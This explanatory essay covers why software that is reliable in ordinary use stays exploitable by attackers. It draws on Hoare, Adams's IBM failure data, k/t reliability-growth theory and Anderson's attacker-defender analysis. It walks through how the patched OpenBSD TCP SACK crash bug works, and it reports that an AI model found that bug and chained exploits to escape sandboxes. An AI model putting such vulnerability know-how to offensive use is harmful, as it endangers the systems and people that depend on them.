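# Software That Is Reliable in Ordinary Use but Exploitable by Adversaries

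## Reliability and security are different properties

Software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a given time under ordinary use. Software security is the ability of a program to keep its guarantees, such as limits on who may read a file, under attack. Most mature operating systems, browsers and network programs are reliable enough to run for months without trouble, yet researchers still find ways to break into them.

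Software became more reliable than the people who had studied the problem longest expected. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare (1996) recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect unreliable components to severely limit the size of programs. By crude estimates, professional programmers delivered code with one to ten errors per thousand lines, and any one of them could in principle upset the whole system. Such warnings prompted a large research effort on proving programs correct mathematically, to which Hoare gave most of his academic career. By 1996 the warnings had not come true, though hardly anyone had proved their software correct. Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and took thousands of updates a year. One analysis reliably traced several thousand deaths to dependence on computers,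 and attributed only about ten of them to software errors.

Hoare credited four practices, all familiar from other branches of engineering. Managers made designers defend their work before reviewers at every stage. Testers wrote severe tests, and the better firms treated a failed test as evidence of flaws in their methods as well as in the product. Programmers debugged, correcting the errors that testers and customers ran into. They also over-engineered, adding spare memory, duplicate checks, and audit programs that reset suspicious records to safe values. In one embedded system, these audits increased the time between crashes from hours to months.

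Debugging differs from the other methods because it corrects errors one at a time and leaves all the others in place. Hoare compared the remaining errors to mosquitoes that hardly ever bite. He thought debugging worked because people use even the most general-purpose programs in "highly stereotyped ways", which exercise a tiny proportion of the possible paths through the code. In normal testing and operation, less than a fifth of a large system's code ever runs. Once programmers have fixed the errors on the paths that customers take, reports of new errors fall to a low and almost constant rate.

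That account depends on customers keeping to their usual paths, which attackers do not do. Thirteen years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) admitted that he had been badly wrong to expect testing to become less effective as programs grew. He also reported that industry finally became interested in proof because of hackers, who exploit vulnerabilities that "no reasonable test strategy could ever remove". His examples were race conditions, which are errors that depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, and dead code that an attacker reactivates.

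### Terms

A bug is a mistake in a program's code or design, and it may never show up in use. A failure happens when a running program does something it should not. A vulnerability is a bug that someone can use to break a security property, such as who may read data, who may run code, or whether a service stays up. An exploit is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into an effect the attacker wants. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) points out that a vulnerability is only a potential weakness until somebody writes an exploit for it.

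A program's operational profile is the distribution of inputs it receives in ordinary use. For a browser, it covers the pages people visit, weighted by popularity. For an operating system's networking code, it covers the packets that other machines send when their software is working properly.

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. In a buffer overflow, the program writes past the end of a block of memory into whatever lies next to it. In a use after free, the program keeps using a block it has already given back, which may now hold other data. An attacker who controls the stray write can sometimes change what the program does next, so these bugs can be a serious security problem even when they have little effect on ordinary users.

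C and C++ permit memory errors because they let programmers use pointers, which are memory addresses, directly and leave most of the checking to them. An ordinary C array does not store its length, so the language does not stop a program from writing to the fiftieth element of a forty-element array. The programmer also decides when to release memory, and the program can still use old copies of its address afterwards. Java, Python and Rust prevent most of these errors by default, though each has a way to access raw memory. Carlini and colleagues note that critical software such as operating systems, browsers and core utilities is written in C and C++, and that code that deals with hardware must at some point handle raw addresses.

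### The same inputs, with and without a distribution

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) describes reliability and security in the same terms. Each bug corresponds to a subset of all the inputs a program might receive, and any input in that subset causes a failure. How often ordinary users see the failure depends on how often their inputs fall in the subset.

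In symbols, let F be the set of inputs that cause a failure, and let P(x) be the probability that the operational profile assigns to input x. If each input causes or does not cause a failure on its own, the probability of failure on one input is

P(F) = the sum of P(x) over all x in F.

A program can have a very large F and still be very reliable if P is close to zero throughout F, while a program with a single bad input can be useless if people send that input every day.

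Security depends on a different set of inputs, the set A that an adversary can construct. An adversary is anyone or anything that chooses inputs to make a system fail in a way that benefits the adversary. The program is secure against that adversary if no input in A breaks a security property, regardless of the input's probability under P. The inputs handled during years of trouble-free service are a sample from P, so they support a good estimate of P(F) but provide almost no information about inputs with zero probability under P.

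An adversary is limited to the inputs it can construct. An input containing somebody else's secret key is possible, but an attacker who cannot obtain or guess the key cannot send it. Other inputs can be constructed only with effort. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring security against the effort an attacker expends, including money, time and skill, whereas reliability engineers measure against running time. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a deliberate breach, so its hours of operation are a poor guide to its resistance to attack. They offered the idea tentatively and listed open questions about it. They also noticed that a model based on program inputs handles some cases badly, such as the bribery of staff, and wanted to define the system broadly enough to include them.

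### The OpenBSD TCP bug

OpenBSD is a free operating system with a strong reputation for security, and many firewalls and routers run it. In March 2026 its developers patched a bug that had been in its networking code since 1998. Two weeks later, Carlini and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that their language model Claude Mythos Preview had found the bug during a search of the source code.

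The bug concerns TCP, the protocol that numbers the bytes of a connection so that the receiver can put them in order and report what has arrived. Originally, a receiver could acknowledge only an unbroken run of bytes from the start. If packet 3 of 10 was lost, the receiver could acknowledge only packets 1 and 2, and the sender would then resend packets 4 to 10 even though they had arrived. A 1996 extension, selective acknowledgement (SACK), lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges. OpenBSD added it in 1998.

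To use these reports, the sending machine keeps a list of holes, ranges it has sent that the other side has not acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and has acknowledgements for 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list holds one hole, bytes 11 to 14. When a new range arrives, the kernel (the core of the operating system) goes through the list and shrinks or deletes the holes that the range fills. If the range reveals a new gap past the end, the kernel also attaches a new hole to the last one on the list.

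Before any of this, the code checked that the end of the acknowledged range lay within the data it had sent, but it didn't check the start. This is harmless by itself, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The machine crashes when one range both deletes the only hole on the list and requires a new one at the end. The list is then empty, so the kernel has no last hole to attach the new one to, and it writes through a null pointer, one that points to nothing. For both to happen, the start of the range must be at or below the start of the hole and above the highest byte acknowledged so far. That highest byte always lies beyond the hole, so no number should pass both tests. The programmers relied on this. A comment in the source code, still visible in OpenBSD's (2026) patch, describes the pointer to the last hole with the words "and it's not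 NULL".

A number can pass both because of how OpenBSD compares sequence numbers. These numbers have 32 bits, so they restart at 0 after 4,294,967,295, and byte 5 may come after byte 4,294,967,290. An ordinary "less than" comparison would put byte 5 first. OpenBSD instead subtracts the second number from the first, reads the 32-bit result as a signed number, and treats the first number as earlier if the result is negative. Subtracting 4,294,967,290 from 5 this way gives 11, which correctly places byte 5 eleven positions later. The method works whenever the two numbers are less than 2^31 apart, half the full range, as genuine sequence numbers in one connection always are.

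A twelve-hour clock shows what happens at greater distances. Suppose one hour counts as earlier than another if going clockwise from the second to the first takes six hours or more. By this rule 11 is earlier than 1, as it should be. Now suppose the hole starts at 2 and the highest acknowledged byte is 3. Going clockwise from 2 to 8 takes six hours, so 8 is earlier than 2. Going clockwise from 8 to 3 takes seven, so 3 is earlier than 8. The number 8 therefore comes both before the start of the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte.

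Because nothing checked the start of the range, an attacker could place it about 2^31 away from the real data, where both comparisons were true. The kernel then deleted the hole, tried to attach a new one and crashed. Any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections was vulnerable, and an attacker could crash it again after each restart. With the patch, the kernel skips any range that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte and tests the pointer before using it.

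Ordinary traffic has probably never triggered the crash, according to Michael Plura's *OpenBSD 7.9*, a report for the German technology publisher Heise. The crash requires a start 2,147,483,648 positions away from the real gap, which a connection between two working machines does not produce. An operator could therefore have logged the failures of OpenBSD firewalls for 27 years and accurately estimated a very long mean time to failure (the average running time before a failure, for a given operational profile) without recording any sign of this bug.

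In 2019, Check Point Research's *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* had already examined the same list of holes with an attack in mind. It described how an attacker could make the list grow very long. Adding a hole to a sorted list takes time proportional to its length, so the time to add n holes grows with n², and the victim's processor ends up doing little else. The paper suggested capping the list at a length common in real traffic, and OpenBSD put a limit in place. Both the 2019 and 2026 fixes refuse inputs that a genuine peer would not send. The 2019 fix did not add the missing check on the start of the range, which remained absent for seven more years.

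OpenBSD labeled the 2026 patch a "reliability fix", according to Plura. OpenBSD sorts its corrections into reliability and security, and it lists other crashes that a malicious server can cause under reliability too. By the definitions above, the bug is a vulnerability, because it let a stranger shut down a firewall at a moment of their choosing. It is much more doubtful that the bug was ever a reliability problem, because no ordinary user seems to have encountered it. The label is still defensible if security means keeping intruders out, since the bug gave an attacker no data and no control.

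### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

The best-known name for this distinction comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham on cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other and authorize payments. Experts kept getting these protocols wrong, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham argued that this happens because an opponent on the network can alter messages at will, so the designer is in effect programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

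One of their cases is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked what the customer typed against it. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief with a card encoder could put a victim's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and withdraw the victim's money. The system worked for honest customers because they did not rewrite their cards.

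In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two parties, Alice and Bob, to confirm each other's identity by exchanging encrypted random numbers. Alice sends Bob a number and her name, Bob returns her number with one of his own, and Alice sends Bob's number back. Only the intended recipient can decrypt each message, so a correct answer seems to prove who sent it. Seventeen years later Lowe found a flaw. If Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest Charlie, he can pass her opening message on to Bob under her name and forward Bob's reply to her. She decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Charlie, who uses it to convince Bob that he is Alice. Anderson and Needham compared this to playing two grandmasters at postal chess by relaying the moves between them. Including the parties' names in the messages fixes the flaw.

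"Programming Satan's Computer" contrasts its subject with the "more commonplace task" of programming Murphy's computer, named after the saying that whatever can go wrong will. Bruce Schneier explained the difference in his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook, *Security Engineering*. A program on Murphy's computer has to survive random errors and mistakes, while one on Satan's faces an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. Schneier wrote that he had used the paper's phrase ever since it appeared, and that he had made the same point repeatedly in his book *Secrets and Lies*. He and Anderson did the most to popularize it.

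Restarting after a fault, one of the items on Hoare's 1996 list, works much better against accidents than against attackers. Real-time systems often recover from an unexplained fault by restarting quickly from a recent good state, and Hoare asked who would care whether a rare software error or a passing hardware fault had caused it. This is sensible for accidental faults, because the same combination of events is unlikely to recur soon. But when an attacker exploits the OpenBSD bug, a restart helps only until the attacker sends the same packets again.

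## Theory: why debugging leaves most bugs in place

### Hoare's mosquitoes

The OpenBSD bug lasted 27 years because ordinary traffic never triggered it, so nobody had a failure to report. Hoare suspected that large programs contain enormous numbers of such bugs. He noted that swatting mosquitoes one at a time does nothing to control an infestation, yet fixing software bugs one at a time seems to work very well, since the rate at which new ones turn up drops quickly, at least at first. To explain this, he conjectured that software has two very different populations of bugs. One kind causes failures right away, so programmers soon find and fix it. The other hardly ever causes failures, so people can live comfortably with many more bugs of that kind.

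Because people use programs in such stereotyped ways, the bugs that affect ordinary use show up early. A programmer's first tests of new code catch typing slips and misunderstandings, usually the first time a line runs. Regression tests, the stored checks that a team reruns after every change, find more bugs and then stop finding any. When the customer gets the program, nearly all the remaining bugs of this kind appear in the first runs of the customer's existing work. Users who run into an oddity later often find it easier to work around than to report.

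Hoare made a rough estimate of how many rare errors remain in software after debugging. Once error reports have settled down, analysis of a typical new error often suggests that it would not recur for 5,000 years if left unfixed. Such an error causes an average of 1/5,000 of a failure per year, so if customers find 100 new ones each year, the code must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them. Fixing all 100 each year removes only 0.02% of the total, so it would take a thousand years to cut the error rate by a fifth, even if no fix introduced a new error. He concluded that past a certain stage the customer and the supplier are both better off leaving such errors alone.

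He called this a crude extrapolation, and he ended the paper by asking whether anyone had observed the two populations in practice.

### Adams's data from IBM

Relevant data had been in print for twelve years. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM asked whether customers should install fixes for bugs that had not yet troubled them. He examined several years of failure reports on nine widely used IBM products, including the MVS operating system, and traced each failure to its origin. He modeled each bug as causing failures at random, at its own characteristic rate over running time. Cobb and Mills reproduced his results in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (1990). Averaged over the nine products, the results are as follows.

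| Average time before one user meets the bug (years) | Share of all bugs fixed | Share of the failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A bug that would take 5,000 years to cause a failure for one user can still be found, because across 5,000 installations it causes about one failure a year. The last column is each class's share of bugs divided by its average time to failure, scaled to total 100%. The two classes that cause failures least often account for 61.6% of the fixes and 2.9% of the failures, while the two that cause them most often account for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. The nine products hardly differ, with the class that causes failures least often holding between 31% and 34% of the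 bugs in each.

The rates in the table vary smoothly over a factor of more than 3,000, with no gap between vicious and gentle bugs, and the classes with lower rates contain more bugs. Hoare's two populations are better seen as the ends of one continuous range, but his main point holds, since a tiny minority of bugs causes most of the trouble. The real number of bugs is also larger than the table suggests, because Adams could count only those that some user had encountered.

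Adams used this to advise on when to install fixes. Removing a bug is worth as much as the trouble it would otherwise cause, and most of the benefit comes from removing a fairly small number of bugs that cause frequent failures and that users find early in a product's life. He weighed this benefit against the work of preparing, distributing and installing fixes, and the risk that a fix contains a new mistake. For most bugs found after the code had seen some hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical user should install a fix only once the bug had caused a problem. That is sensible if bugs are triggered only by accident, but much less so if someone might trigger them on purpose.

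Cobb and Mills used the same figures to argue for usage testing over coverage testing. Coverage testing tries to exercise every path through a program. It is as likely to find a rare bug as a frequent one, so about 62% of the repair budget would go to bugs that cause 2.9% of failures. Usage testing draws its cases at random from the expected pattern of use, so it tends to find the frequent bugs first. By their calculation, a fix that comes from usage testing adds about 21 times as much to the mean time to failure as one that comes from coverage testing. A team that follows their advice gets the most reliability from its repair budget but leaves nearly all the rare bugs in place.

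### From one bug to a large program

The chance that a single bug escapes detection falls exponentially as testing goes on. The failure rate of a large system falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t after t tests. Adams was the first to measure this pattern. In *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball set out to explain how exponential decay for each bug could produce the slower decline for the whole system. They first presented the work at a Cambridge seminar in May 1996, and Bishop and Bloomfield published a similar result that year in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*.

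Suppose testers draw each test at random from a fixed distribution, and let E_i be the fraction of tests that trigger bug i. One test misses the bug with probability 1 − E_i, so t independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − E_i)^t. When E_i is small, this is very nearly

exp(−E_i t).

If one test in a thousand triggers a particular bug, that bug has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tests, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000.

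A bug can cause failures later only if it survives, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t tests is

E_i × exp(−E_i t).

This is small for a frequent bug, because testers have almost certainly found it, and small for a very rare bug, because it hardly ever strikes. The contribution is greatest in between. Its derivative with respect to E_i is (1 − E_i t) exp(−E_i t), which is zero when E_i = 1/t, and at that point the contribution equals 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No bug can contribute more than this, whatever its rate. A program that starts with N0 bugs therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

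N0 / (et).

Bishop and Bloomfield derived this ceiling. To apply it, an engineer needs an estimate of the initial number of bugs and a record of how long the program has run, but no data on failures. With 10,000 initial bugs and a million tests, the ceiling is about one failure in 272 tests.

Brady and colleagues wanted the actual curve as well as a ceiling. Let N be the number of bugs left after t tests and E the program's total failure rate. If testers fix every bug they trigger, bugs disappear at the rate at which tests fail:

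dN/dt = −E.

They then proved that E is at most k/t for some constant k smaller than N0. The proof uses a quantity modelled on entropy, but a short argument gives the same bound. Fixing bugs lowers the failure rate, so the current rate cannot exceed the average rate so far. That average is the number of bugs removed divided by t, and there are only N0 bugs to remove.

In a large system, they argued, the failure rate stays close to k/t over a very wide range of t. This happens when the bugs' rates have a particular spread, in which the number of bugs with rates between r and r + dr is (k/r) dr. Adding up the contributions of all these bugs gives

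E = ∫ r × (k/r) × exp(−rt) dr = k ∫ exp(−rt) dr = k/t.

With this spread, every tenfold band of rates holds the same number of bugs, about 2.3k. Bugs that strike once in a thousand to ten thousand tests are as numerous as bugs that strike once in a million to ten million. Testing ten times as long clears roughly one more band. Substituting k/t into the equation for dN/dt and integrating gives the number of bugs left:

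N ≈ N0 − k log t,

where log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a program starts with 10,000 bugs and k = 100. After a million tests it fails once in 10,000 tests and has about 8,620 bugs left. After 100 million tests it fails once in a million tests and has about 8,160 left. The extra testing made the program a hundred times more reliable by removing about 460 bugs (100 × log 100), less than 5% of the original number. Another hundredfold improvement would take 10 billion tests in total and remove another 460. Users would find the program excellent, but more than three-quarters of its original bugs would remain.

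The slow decline depends on bugs having a wide spread of rates, and mathematics alone cannot guarantee that they do. If all 10,000 bugs had the same rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 tests would probably remove them all. Adams's table is the main evidence that the rates of real bugs are spread out. Each of its classes has a rate about 3.2 times that of the next rarer class, so the k/r spread implies that every class has an equal share of the bugs. The two rarest classes come fairly close, at 33.4% and 28.2%. Towards the frequent end, each class's share is between a third and three-fifths smaller than that of the next rarer class. Brady and colleagues noted this change of slope and called the overall agreement good, though it is good mainly for the rare bugs.

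Experiments on much smaller programs support the same conclusion. In *Software reliability*, Nagel and Skrivan ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate the failure rate of each error. The rates varied widely, and the logarithm of a program's failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as the number of corrected errors rose. The k/t formulas imply a straight line, because if a program has lost k log t bugs and fails at the rate k/t, each further bug removed lowers the logarithm of the failure rate by 1/k. In one of their programs the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs, which corresponds to a k of about 0.7.

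### Murphy's law

Brady and colleagues gave the name Murphy's law to a further consequence, that debugging removes only as many bugs as it must for the program to pass its tests. Programmers have to fix the bugs that the tests trigger, but ordinary debugging fixes no others, so every bug that no test triggered remains.

They also gave a statistical version, again by analogy with thermodynamics. Let p_i be the probability that bug i survives. They defined a "free energy".

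F = Σ p_i (log p_i + E_i t − 1) / t

and showed that F is smallest when each p_i equals exp(−E_i t), the survival probability derived above. At that point F equals −N/t, so they read the minimum of F as a maximum of N, the number of surviving bugs. The simpler argument makes the same point without the physics.

The paper compares debugging to evolution. Foxes catch the slowest rabbits first, which quickly raises the population's average speed but leaves most other hereditary defects in place. This helps the species adapt with as few early deaths as possible and keep its genetic variety. Debugging similarly leaves the largest possible number of bugs in the software, and these can cause failures when people start using the program differently.

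Focused testing makes the problem worse. Suppose a team runs a million tests on one tenth of a uniform program. That tenth ends up in the state it would have reached after ten million random tests of the whole program, so the team measures a low failure rate. The other nine tenths keep all their bugs. Brady and colleagues concluded that a tester's failure rate is almost useless for predicting how the program will behave for a customer whose inputs differ. This matched their experience as developers, when one team would reach the point of diminishing returns and the next tester would quickly find several important bugs. They recommended having different people test in parallel.

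A component that runs in only one of every n tests has had t/n tests of its own, so it fails at a higher rate, k/(t/n), each time it runs. Because it runs only 1/n of the time, it adds as much to the overall failure rate as busy code of the same original quality, while holding about k log n more bugs. Someone who can force the component to run can make the software fail at the higher rate.

### What the derivation assumes

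Every step above treats E_i as constant, which is true only while the inputs come from the same distribution. If customers change their habits, a bug that almost no test used to trigger may appear every day, and the earlier tests offer no protection against it. The k/t curve and the N0/(et) ceiling then no longer hold. An attacker's inputs are the extreme case of such a change. Ordinary upgrades have a similar effect. Hoare observed that the error rate often rises sharply again when the supplier delivers a new version, before the old one has had time to settle.

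The ceiling on the failure rate also depends on how well debugging works. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if a bug causes d failures before anyone corrects it, the ceiling rises by a factor of d, as though the program had run for only 1/d of the time. A bug that corrupts a result without anyone noticing has, in effect, a very large d.

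Faulty fixes are harder to allow for, and accounts of Adams's findings on them differ. Cobb and Mills, who wanted programmers to replace debugging with proof, reported that Adams traced most failures to fixes for earlier failures. Brady and colleagues cited the same study for a milder correction, in which debugging removes bugs at 85% of the ideal rate. That figure barely changes their derivation. If Cobb and Mills are right, each fix adds something like half a new bug or more, and reliability grows much more slowly. Brady and colleagues thought that automated tests largely solve the problem because a team can rerun them after every fix, although such tests catch only new bugs in the areas they cover.

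Bishop and Bloomfield also assumed that bugs do not interact. In practice, one bug can hide another, for instance by stopping the program before it reaches the second bug. Correctly fixing the first bug then makes the hidden one cause failures more often, which can make the program less reliable.

The k/t curve applies only to programs with many bugs. In a program with only a few, the most frequent bug dominates the failure rate, which falls exponentially as testing goes on. The N0/(et) ceiling still holds, since its derivation works even for a single bug.

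### The limits of demonstrating reliability by testing

If the failure rate is k/t, the mean time to failure is t/k, so a program's reliability grows only in proportion to the time people have spent running and correcting it. Engineers who build aircraft controls or nuclear plants need to know that their software is reliable before they use it, often to a standard that would take far longer to test than is feasible.

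In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait that long for a single failure. With ten copies the wait is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. One failure would give only a very uncertain estimate of the mean time to failure, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

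Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait with reliability growth models, formulas for how the failure rate falls as people find and fix bugs. They would fit a curve to the bugs found so far and read off the reliability of the corrected program. Butler and Finelli tried this with the Nagel and Skrivan data. A system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so the requirement allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. In the program that went from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs, each fix divided the failure rate by about four. If that continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but waiting for the 23rd bug to cause a failure would alone take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding waits ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the same trend continues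 for eleven orders of magnitude below the last measured point.

Testing can take decades even when it runs much faster than real operation. For a system that receives one input a minute and is tested at a thousand times that rate, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug alone would take between 19 and 66 years. A system that handles one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 days, but hardly any real-time control system is that slow. Testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

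A long record without failures gives less assurance than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if all failure rates seem equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for a time T without failing will survive a further time t with probability T/(T + t). After one year without failure, it has an even chance of a second and about a 9% chance of ten more. Bishop and Bloomfield compared this with their own worst case for a program known to have begun with exactly one bug, which testers would have fixed if it had appeared. For that program, the chance of a second year without failure is at least 75%.

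The prospects are much better if a program may have no bugs at all. Suppose good evidence other than testing puts the chance that a small program contains any bug at 10%. By Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation, it then has at least a 90% chance of running without failure for any length of time. After a year without failure, they would give it about a 90% chance of running another hundred years without one, while Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about 1%.

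## Theory: what changes when an adversary chooses the inputs

Debugging leaves many rare bugs that ordinary users hardly ever encounter. How much they matter for security depends on how quickly an attacker can find one compared with how quickly the defenders can remove it. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) analyzes this using the k/t law, under which a large program fails about k/t times an hour after t hours of testing and correction, where k is a constant.

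### Easier searching helps both sides

Anderson was responding to a dispute about open source software. Supporters said that publishing the code lets many people find and fix its bugs, while opponents said that it lets attackers find them too. Anderson argued that both effects are real and that in an ideal case they cancel.

Let λ be the factor by which withholding the source code makes each bug harder to find. If testers have worked for t hours with the code and the company then withholds it, an attacker finds bugs λ times more slowly, at the rate

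k/(λt).

But suppose the testers never had the code either. Their t hours then did only the work of t/λ hours with it, so someone who did have the code would find the remaining bugs at the rate k/(t/λ), which is λk/t. An attacker without it is λ times slower, and finds them at the rate

(1/λ) × λk/t = k/t.

That would be the rate if everyone had the code from the start. Anderson illustrates this with a program in which testers would find one bug after 10 minutes and another after 42. If searching becomes seven times harder, finding them takes 70 minutes and nearly five hours. Testers then fix fewer bugs, but the remaining bugs are also seven times harder for the attacker to find.

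The cancellation relies on the k/r spread, in which every tenfold band of rates holds the same number of bugs. Making every bug ten times harder to find moves each band's bugs into the next band down, so the count in each band stays the same.

Anderson expected a company to quickly lose any advantage it gained by testing with the source code and then releasing the program without it. Even with λ as high as 100, fifty insiders do only as much testing as 5,000 outsiders, and a big product can have tens of thousands of outside testers.

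Anderson's later revision, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, states the conditions for this equivalence. There must be many independent bugs, and people must find them at random and fix them immediately. Anderson compares the result to a theorem in economics that several kinds of auction raise the same amount of money on average under ideal conditions. Real auctions differ greatly, and the theorem is useful because it directs attention to the reasons.

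He was also puzzled that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so, he reasoned, should have been that much more reliable. He guessed that Linux made up the gap through better code or better testing. The k/t law accounts for the equal counts without assuming either. With U users, testing time after y years is proportional to U × y, so each user meets new bugs at a rate of k/(Uy), and all U users together report k/y a year. The number of users cancels, so the law predicts equal counts for two systems of similar age and initial quality.

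### The attacker needs only one bug

Even if an attacker and a defender find bugs at the same rate, the defender has the harder job, because the attacker needs only one bug that the defender has missed. Anderson's example is a system with 10^6 bugs, each with a mean time to failure of 10^9 hours. Together they cause 10^6/10^9 failures an hour, or one every 1,000 hours, so an attacker who tests at random finds a bug in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the attacker's bug is about 0.1%.

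The example first appeared a year earlier, in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*. Paddy wants to steal a list of informers from the British Army's computers for the IRA and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, who defends the computers, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours a year. Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the first year and has a 10% chance of knowing Paddy's. Anderson's own assumptions actually give 10,000 bugs and 1%, which makes Brian's position worse. At the corrected rate, Paddy has about ten bugs after ten years, and Brian probably doesn't know about nine of them.

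A defender must test for about 690 million hours to have an even chance of finding a particular bug, because the chance of missing it is then exp(−0.69), or about one half. The attacker needed 1,000 hours. In general, if a system has M equally rare bugs that an attacker could use, the defender must do about 0.69 × M times as much work as the attacker. The two sides are roughly on a par if there is one bug, but the defender's task is hopeless if there are a million.

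### Attackers direct their search

Paddy samples inputs at random, as Brian does, but real attackers do better. Suppose a program misbehaves when a 32-bit field holds one particular value. A random tester has one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting it on each try, while an attacker who reads the code can see the value and send it. The effort that attacker needs to find the bug depends on how hard the code is to understand, and hardly at all on how often the bug appears in ordinary use.

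Penetration testers, whom organizations hire to break into their systems, work this way. Irvine's *Security* describes a method in which a team lists suspected flaws, looking especially where the design is ambiguous or a mechanism bypasses the usual checks. The team ranks its suspicions by likelihood, seriousness and the work needed to check them. When it confirms a flaw, it looks for others of the same kind.

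Attackers broke into iPhones through iMessage with an exploit called FORCEDENTRY, which Beer and Groß (2021) of Google's Project Zero attributed to the spyware company NSO Group. Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop forever in iMessage, so the phone copied each one before showing the message. The copying routine ignored the ".gif" in the file's name and worked out the format from the contents. Anyone who could send a message could therefore reach more than 20 image decoders, probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The attackers chose the decoder for JBIG2, a 1990s format for compressing scanned office documents. iMessage users have little reason to send JBIG2 scans with a ".gif" name, so years of ordinary messaging would hardly have tested that decoder.

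Anderson was not sure that focus by itself favors attackers. If bugs are scattered at random, concentrating on one part of the code gains nothing. But he noticed that security failures often occur in the boring parts, such as device drivers, perhaps because managers give these to the least able programmers. Neglected code has also had less testing, so by the k/t law it has more bugs left. Defenders can study such code too, and then λ falls for both sides. But defenders have to do this everywhere, while attackers can pick one place, an imbalance Anderson compared to a sheriff's men guarding every bank on the Wild West frontier against bandits.

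Motivation also affects how well people find flaws. When Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, and they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. Anderson thought evaluators paid by the vendor are often not nearly as good at finding flaws as attackers this motivated.

### Attackers combine bugs

Suppose two independent bugs each affect one ordinary input in a million. Because the probabilities multiply, both affect the same input only once in a trillion, and an engineer concerned with reliability can safely ignore the combination. But an attacker who knows how to trigger each bug can trigger them in turn, and the work of finding both is only the sum of the work of finding each.

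Combinations of bugs also far outnumber the bugs themselves. The program in the earlier k/t example still had about 8,160 bugs after 100 million tests, which can form about 33 million pairs. Nearly all of these pairs are useless, but an attacker needs only one that works. The OpenBSD crash came from such a combination, in which a missing check on the start of a range was harmless until combined with quirks in how sequence numbers are compared.

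Attackers now routinely chain vulnerabilities to break into browsers and phones, because the makers run risky code in sandboxes, which limit what a compromised program can reach. FORCEDENTRY began with a memory error in the image decoder and then had to escape the sandbox around it. According to Beer and Groß (2022), the escape used only logic bugs, which are mistakes in what the software permits, and no further memory corruption. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had written a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

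A chain also gives defenders more chances, because fixing any one of its bugs breaks it.

### Attackers reuse what works

An attacker who has found an input that triggers one of Adams's 5,000-year bugs can use it on 5,000 machines in an afternoon. If finding the input took 1,000 hours, that is 12 minutes of work per machine.

NSO sells its exploits as a packaged service to governments that cannot build their own. Its customers needed only a phone number or Apple username to target someone with FORCEDENTRY, and the victim did not have to click on anything. But each use risks exposing the exploit. Citizen Lab, a group that investigates spyware, captured FORCEDENTRY after someone used it against a Saudi activist. On September 13, 2021, Apple released an update that fixed the bug on every phone that installed it. Defenders can copy a fix as easily as attackers can copy an exploit, provided that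 somebody notices the attack.

### Exploits as programs for an unintended machine

An attacker who triggers a bug still has to make it do something useful. To do so, the attacker finds a kind of unintended computer inside the target and programs it by sending inputs. Security researchers call this a weird machine, a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk.

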